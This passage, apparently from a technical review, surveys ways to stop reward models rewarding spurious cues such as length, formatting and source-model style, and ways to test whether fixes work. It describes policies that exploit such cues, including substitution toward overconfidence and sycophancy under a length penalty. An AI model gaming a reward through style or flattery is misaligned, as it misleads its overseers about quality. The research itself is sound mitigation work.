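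In the Schrödinger's cat example from RM-Bench, an extra clause raised the wrong answer's score to 0.18 above the correct one's, which gave the correct answer a 46% chance of being preferred. Training on that pair, with the wrong answer as rejected, lowers the value the reward model gives to the clause.

These pairs carry two risks. First, too many of them would teach the reward model to dislike the feature. If the quality difference adds 1.0 to the score gap and the feature, now always on the rejected side, has weight w, the gap is 1.0 − w, so the loss keeps falling as w drops below zero. Second, only the rejected response has passed through the rewriter, so the rewriter's wording becomes a new source cue for rejection. Rewriting the chosen response as well, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for their test pairs, would avoid the second problem.

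### Adding ties

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose tie training, in which a developer adds tie pairs to the ordinary preference data. Each tie pair contains two responses of equal quality that differ in style, and the developer labels one of them "chosen" at random. The DPO loss stays the same.

Random labels on ties increase the reward model's loss, on average, when it favours either response. In the earlier example of a reward model with a source flag, model A wins 90% of the pairs and the best score gap from the flag alone is 2.2. Suppose a quarter of the data is now ties between an answer from A and an equally good one from B. A's overall share of wins is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the best gap falls to ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If A had won every ordinary pair, the best gap would be infinite without the ties and about 1.9 with them.

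Quality is equal in a tie, so it cancels, and the pair puts no pressure on the weight that the model gives to quality. For small score gaps, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that ties shrink the weight on an irrelevant feature to at most this fraction of its former size:

(1 − t) / ((1 − t) + t × k)

Here t is the share of ties in the data, and k is the average squared difference in the feature within ties, divided by the same average within ordinary pairs. If k = 5, the weight falls to 64% of its former size with 10% ties and to 38% with 25% ties. Ties therefore reduce the weight more when their responses differ sharply in style.

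In the neural-network experiment described earlier, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy on reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%. On small datasets, however, the ties made little visible difference.

In the hotel experiment, the researchers used hotels of nearly equal value that differed as much as possible in irrelevant attributes such as lobby size. Accuracy on pairs like those in training stayed at 92%. It rose from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant attributes no longer predicted the better hotel, and from 64% to 87% when they favoured the worse one. A model that ignored those attributes would do equally well on both tests, so the higher score on the second test suggests that this model had begun to count them slightly against a hotel.

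Natural ties may be less helpful. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives two versions of DPO that assign a probability to a tie. In machine translation and summarisation, these versions could train on tied pairs without the drop in performance that those pairs otherwise caused. People may call two translations equal because they can't decide which of several real differences matters most, and picking a winner at random then adds noise to what the model learns about quality.

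### Choosing which ties to add

Training on a tie changes nothing if the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward. *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026) therefore first trains a model without ties, measures the gap between its implicit rewards for the two responses in each candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the widest gaps. Once the model is trained, choosing the ties only requires running it.

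In the simplified model behind the method, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the gap and tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A tie with a gap of 2 should have about 76 times the expected benefit of a tie with a gap of 0.2. The formula holds for small amounts of added data and assumes that the style differences in ties follow the same pattern as those in ordinary pairs.

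The researchers tested this with DPO on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using 5,000 ordinary pairs and up to 2,000 ties. One task was a harder version of the hotel choice. The other used PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safe answer was always the better one, and the researchers usually inserted more blue diamond emojis into it than into the other answer. They made ties by pairing the safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds. The table shows accuracy when the cue favours the worse answer and when it carries no information.

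| Ties added | Hotels, cue reversed | Hotels, cue uninformative | Emojis, cue reversed | Emojis, cue uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the widest gaps | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without ties, the hotel figures were 30.5% and 73.4%. Selection nearly closed the gap between the two hotel tests, so the model had stopped using the irrelevant attributes rather than reversing them. The emoji cue was harder to remove, and removing it with all the ties lowered accuracy on pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%.

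The order of training matters too. A model that had already learned the shortcut reached only 80.2% on the reversed test after further training on all 2,000 hotel ties, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on everything from the start. It also remained as sensitive to the irrelevant attributes as before.

In both tasks, the researchers could construct ties easily because they knew the irrelevant feature and could change it exactly. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues describe building good ties at scale as an open problem.

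### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, make pairs without identifying any feature. RRM stands for robust reward model, and the method borrows responses written for other prompts in the same dataset. It adds two kinds of pair:

- an answer to the prompt against a borrowed response, with the answer labelled as chosen
- two borrowed responses, labelled as a tie (a "neutral" pair)

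For the pan question, a borrowed response might be a commercial model's answer about visa rules, with bold text and numbered steps. It loses to "Dry it right after you wash it and wipe on a little oil", even though it has every cue of the model that usually wins. It ties with a borrowed poem. The preferred source's features, known or unknown, now appear in losing responses as well.

The researchers started from about 700,000 pairs, the largest share from UltraFeedback, and trained a first reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The scheme can make 14 new pairs for each original one, so they ran the first reward model on half of the new pairs and kept only those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs.

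| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| … difficult chat pairs | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| … reasoning pairs | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Policy's average answer length, in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The last two rows describe policies trained with DPO on pairs that each reward model had labelled. The gain came mostly from the pairs with one borrowed response. A version without neutral pairs reached a win rate of 51.7% and did slightly better overall on a second chat benchmark.

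To imitate a stock phrase that one source uses more often, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 10% of chosen responses and retrained both kinds of reward model. They then added the phrase to some of a policy's candidate answers and used each reward model to pick the best. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

However, a reward model trained with RRM can get every pair with one borrowed response right by checking whether an answer is on topic, and still prefer the commercial model's style when both answers are on topic. The shorter answers and the gain on difficult chat pairs suggest that it did not keep a preference for longer answers in this way, but the study did not measure preferences between source models. *Selective Tie Learning* says that its theory doesn't cover neutral pairs, because the two borrowed responses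 in each pair differ in content as well as style.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A trained reward model can be corrected without new pairs. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, 2025) treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve through the scores of many answers of different lengths, then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

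Suppose a 600-character answer scores 1.4 and a 150-character answer scores 1.0. If answers of those lengths score 1.1 and 0.4 on average, subtracting the averages gives calibrated scores of 0.3 and 0.6, so the short answer ranks higher.

Across 33 reward models, calibrating for length raised the RewardBench score by 3.11 points on average, and no model lost more than about one point. A fixed penalty per character raised the score by 2.18 points. The average strength of the correlation between reward and response length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Calibrating for headers, lists and bold text instead of length raised the RewardBench score by 1.86 points.

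Calibration also improved policies trained on the reward model's labels. The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on pairs labelled by FsfairX, one of the reward models in the CHARM study. Calibrating the scores raised the length-corrected win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened the average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters.

The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. When longer answers are better, full calibration removes an advantage they deserve, so Huang and colleagues add a setting that subtracts only part of the curve.

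The same assumption makes the method unsuitable for source models. Subtracting each source's average score would give GPT-4 the same average as a 13-billion-parameter Llama, however much better GPT-4's answers were. CHARM's offset, which relies on Arena ratings, avoids this.

### Penalising or reweighting during training

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses a kernel-invariance method, where a kernel is a function that measures similarity. The method first scores each response on a list of features. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy. The list also includes creativity and helpfulness, which are odd to treat as shortcuts.

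The method then changes the Bradley-Terry loss in two ways. It requires a slightly wider score gap when the two responses are similar on the listed features, which gives more weight to pairs that differ mainly in other ways. It also penalises any correlation between scores and features within each batch of training examples.

On RM-Bench, the resulting reward model averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for Skywork, which uses the same base model but different training data. The resulting model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But its accuracy was 90.6% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 46.9%, close to Skywork's 46.6%, when the wrong answer did. The penalty may allow this because it measures correlation across many prompts at once, so scores can be unrelated to length overall while the reward model still prefers the longer of two answers to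 the same prompt.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet change the weight of each training pair instead. They train a reward model, sample many slight variations of its parameters, and record each variation's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench. If the variations that do better on one training pair also tend to do better on a group of RM-Bench pairs, giving that training pair more weight should lower the loss on the group. They call this predicted effect a susceptibility. They use the susceptibilities to calculate weights that should improve accuracy when the wrong answer is more elaborate and reduce it when the correct answer is more elaborate, then train a new reward model on the weighted data.

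| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Ordinary weights | Three groups of RM-Bench pairs | Fifteen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer more elaborate | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Same style | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Wrong answer more elaborate | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench average | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The three-group version cut the difference between the first and third rows from 45 points to 17, but its average accuracy didn't improve. The finer version, which also separated RM-Bench's subjects, raised the average but lost more on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, because the target and the main test both came from RM-Bench.

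The first version did much worse on safety prompts that a model should answer, and the researchers traced most of the decline to a small class of training pairs. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters and partly worked on a Llama model, so a developer could calculate them once on a small model and reuse them.

### What a developer must know in advance

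| Method | What it requires | Cues in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matching or balancing | A list of features, or the source label | Length, formatting |
| Rewriting both responses | Another model to rewrite them | Source model, for judges only |
| Editing one feature | A list of features, or a model that proposes them | Padding, jargon and similar features |
| Tie training | Pairs of equal quality | Irrelevant hotel attributes |
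| Selective Tie Learning | The same, plus a model trained without ties | Hotel attributes, emojis |
| RRM | Neither features nor source | Length, one planted phrase |
| Post-hoc calibration | A feature that a program can measure | Length, markdown |
| Kernel invariance | A list of features | Length, tone, sycophancy |
| Susceptibility reweighting | A benchmark that separates style from quality | Length and markdown |

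A list of features is a poor starting point for removing a source cue, because most of the cue lies in ordinary word choice. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a reward model during scoring for five features: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. Removing all five would leave most of the cue that identifies GPT-4.

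Several of the tests also leave out source cues by design. The emoji experiment kept only pairs whose two responses came from the same model. GPT-4o wrote both answers to most RM-Bench prompts, so gains there are little evidence of whether a reward model still favours a particular source. Among methods that correct a reward model, only CHARM's offset has been tested directly on source models, and it needs source labels and outside ratings. Fein and colleagues, who found that scores rise with some models' typical phrasing, advise developers to consider source style when selecting training data and when pairing a reward model with a policy.

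Tie training could target a source cue without a list of cues. It needs pairs of equally good responses from different models, but the developer doesn't need to know which model wrote which. The Orca data has about 4,000 candidate pairs that GPT-4 Turbo scored as ties and Argilla discarded. Keeping them with random labels would lower the GPT answer's share of wins from about 78% to 69%, and the best-fitting score gap based on the source flag alone from 1.2 to 0.8. The judge may favour its own family's writing, in which case the weaker model's answer was slightly better in many of these ties. Random labels would then still reduce the reward for sounding like GPT-4, but by less than the true quality of the answers would justify.

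## How can one tell whether a fix has worked?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which they set aside from the same dataset before training. These pairs contain the same source cue as the training pairs, so the test can't detect whether the model relies on that cue. A successful fix can also look like a failure, because it can lower the model's accuracy on these pairs.

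### Why held-out accuracy misleads

In the earlier example, model A's answer is better than model B's in 90% of pairs, and a reward model can pick the better answer from the text alone 80% of the time. The table shows how three reward models would score.

| What the reward model uses | Held-out pairs | Held-out pairs that B won | Same-model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 90% | 0% | 50% |
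| Source and text | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Text only | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A fix that stopped the reward model from using the source model as a cue would lower its held-out accuracy from 90% to 80%, so a developer who kept whichever version scored higher would discard the fix.

The pairs that B won expose the problem, but they make up only 100 of every 1,000 held-out pairs, so accuracy on them has a margin of error of about ±8 points. Data that always prefers the stronger model's response has no such pairs, so the source-only reward model scores 100% on held-out pairs. The text-only reward model scores 74%, because the labels count it as wrong whenever it correctly prefers B's response.

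### What RewardBench can detect

An outside benchmark helps only if its own pairs are free of the cue. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, has many pairs that set a strong model against a weak one. The 100 easiest chat pairs compare GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, an early open model. Another 95 compare Llama 2 70B with Guanaco 13B, using answers of the same average length. More than ten reward models scored at least 90% on these length-matched pairs, so they didn't need a difference in average length to pick the better answer, but they could still have done it by recognising the stronger model.

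A similar weakness affects 447 of the mathematics pairs. In these, the correct solution is a human-written reference and the wrong one comes from a language model, so a model that preferred human writing would get every pair right. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that formats in the reasoning section may contain spurious correlations. The code pairs are a better test because the two programs often differ by only one or two tokens.

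In the benchmark's hard chat section, many rejected answers are polished but answer a slightly different question. The reward model Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on ordinary chat, 57.2% on this section, and 31.3% on 134 pairs built from closely related prompts. A model that couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones would score about 50%, so something in the wrong answers must have led Starling-RM-34B to rate them higher, though the results don't show what it was.

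RewardBench scores also predicted training results less well as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after RLHF.

### What RewardBench 2 adds

*RewardBench 2* usually offers one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original *RewardBench*. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on the new version. Part of that drop comes from the lower chance rate, and a harder test may still contain source cues.

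Its sections differ in how well they control for source. In one section of 160 prompts, each with a precise instruction such as answering without the letter "u", one model wrote all four answers to each prompt. Source cues can help least in this section, and 14 of the 21 best reward models scored below 50% on it. The safety section controls for source less well. Most recent models handled its prompts correctly, so the researchers collected wrong answers from a wider pool that included older, smaller and deliberately unsafe models. Recognising those models could help a reward model there.

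The researchers also tested the effect of source on factual questions. They built some sets of four answers from a single model and others from a mixture of nine. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the two correlated above 0.85. This suggests that source had little effect on these questions, where any of the nine models could supply a right or a wrong answer. It is weaker evidence about data in which one model nearly always wins. Reward models also spotted errors more easily when a model had been told to make them than when they occurred naturally, so planted errors may carry a cue of their own. RM-Bench, which also plants errors in its chat pairs, tests style but not source.

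The benchmark's scores predict some uses of a reward model better than others. Across 113 reward models, the scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answer each reward model picked as the best of 16. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train a version of Tülu 3 8B that had not yet had preference training. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method than GRPO. That version averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO.

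| Reward model's starting model and data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tülu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by six points. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor results, since the three reward models that scored below 43 gave the policy little or no benefit. The researchers attribute the other failures to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, in either their starting models or their training prompts. The same fix could therefore appear to work with one policy and fail with another.

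### When removing one bias feeds another

A reward model often overvalues several features that tend to occur together. If a developer stops rewarding one of them, the policy can still raise its score through the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using a recent Skywork reward model. To discourage long answers, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times. They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself and state how confident it is.

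| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also became slightly more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, which checking only length and MMLU would have missed. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible.

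The loss of accuracy is better established than the explanation for it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower, but they didn't test whether the reward model favored confidence in these runs. The experiment covers only one policy and one reward model, and the 41% has a wide confidence interval (29% to 52%).

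### Why a fixed set of answers isn't enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark that scores only a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful fix from substitution or overcorrection, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. A policy in training writes new answers, in which features that are unrelated in the benchmark may occur together.

Their proof uses a reward that adds together length, a second spurious feature and true quality. The fix removes length. After training, the fix has changed the policy's averages by

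change in quality = −(covariance of quality and length) / β

change in the second feature = −(covariance of that feature and length) / β

Both covariances come from the starting policy's own answers, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, the fix lowers quality by 0.5 if the policy's longer answers tend to be better (a covariance of 0.5), and raises it by 0.5 if they tend to be worse (a covariance of −0.5). The benchmark result is the same in both cases because only the policy differs.

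They define substitution broadly, as any change in another spurious feature, up or down, when quality doesn't improve. In the proof's example, the second feature falls, but it would rise if the sign of one covariance were reversed.

The result has an exception when the benchmark's answers are samples from the starting policy. A tester can then weight each answer by e^(score/β) to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

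Ranking accuracy also does not depend on the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but affects training in the same way as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a fix.

They also prove that comparing the policies trained with and without the fix is enough to tell the outcomes apart, provided the tester can measure true quality and has a list of the spurious features. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure.

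### Published fixes under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published length corrections, Huang and colleagues' calibration and a method by Fein and colleagues that finds the direction in the reward model's internal activity separating long answers from short ones and removes it. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, with and without a correction.

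On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled answers to all prompts. But answers compete only with others to the same prompt, and among the 64 answers to a single prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

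The effect on quality was mixed. The calibrated picks won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons against the uncorrected reward models' picks, and one reward model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other method won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons with four reward models but only 46.2% with the fifth. The effects were small, and the researchers used the calibration's default strength without tuning it. The results do show that a correlation should be computed within each prompt.

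A survey of 30 published works on correcting preference learning found that none had enough evidence to show that a fix worked without side effects. In five, including the two that the researchers re-tested, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better policy output but not enough about other spurious features, and the other 13 didn't measure policy output quality. Some of the fixes may still have worked, since the standard requires measurements that few researchers had thought to make.

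### Testing for a source cue

A developer can combine these lessons into a sequence of tests, starting with the cheapest.

The first check is to predict, for each pair of source models in the training data, that the usual winner will win, and count how often the label agrees. After balancing, agreement should be near 50%, both overall and within each subject. If the dataset doesn't record its sources, a classifier can estimate them from the text. This test measures how well the source predicts the label, but not whether a reward model relies on the source.

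The next check is to score same-model pairs with the reward models from before and after the fix. Accuracy on these pairs should hold steady or rise, even if ordinary held-out accuracy falls. Comparing one reward model's accuracy on same-model and cross-model pairs is less informative, because same-model pairs are often harder. Good same-model accuracy shows that a reward model can judge answers without a source cue, but not that it ignores the cue when there is one. In the opening example, the reward model that uses both source and text gets 80% of same-model pairs right but still prefers A in every cross-model pair. Tie pairs with one answer from each model can catch this, since neither model should win much more than half of them.

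A tougher test is to leave some source models out of training and see how the reward model scores their answers. Leaving out whole families is best, because Ko and colleagues' experiments showed that a family's habits carry over to later versions. The most useful cases are ones where style is a misleading guide to quality, such as a weak model that imitates the usual winner or a strong model with an unfamiliar style. If the reward model rated the imitator higher than human ratings or checked answers justified, that would be good evidence of a style shortcut. Lower accuracy alone would not be good evidence, since new models may also make unfamiliar mistakes. High accuracy is also inconclusive if the new models share the winner's style.

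Rewriting answers tests the cue more directly. One can have a model rewrite a correct answer in another source's style, check that the facts survived, and compare the two scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues also had the answer rewritten back into its original style and compared only the two rewrites, which keeps the rewriter's habits from affecting the result. A large change in score shows that the reward model is responding to the wording. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because source cues often survive paraphrasing.

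The final check is to train one policy with the corrected reward model and another with the uncorrected one, then compare them. Best-of-N sampling takes little compute and can serve as a first check, but it can't replace training. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, the reward model that picked the best answers out of 16 produced one of the worst policies. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies from different families and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy.

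Those three features can be linked in unexpected ways. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could encourage flattery. However, the same study's length-penalty runs showed no clear change in sycophancy.

For a source cue, the developer should also use a classifier to measure whether the policy's writing is moving toward that of the model whose responses usually win. The developer should check quality separately, with methods such as programs that verify mathematics and code, factual questions with known answers, or careful human readers. A judge model trained on similar preferences may share the bias. Testing the policy itself is the only way to measure what the fix does to it, but this can't rule out a shift to a feature that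 nobody measured.

If quality falls, the developer can repeat the training with a weaker correction. An improvement at half strength would mean that the original correction was too strong. If quality doesn't improve at any strength, the correction has probably removed information that the reward model needed to judge quality.
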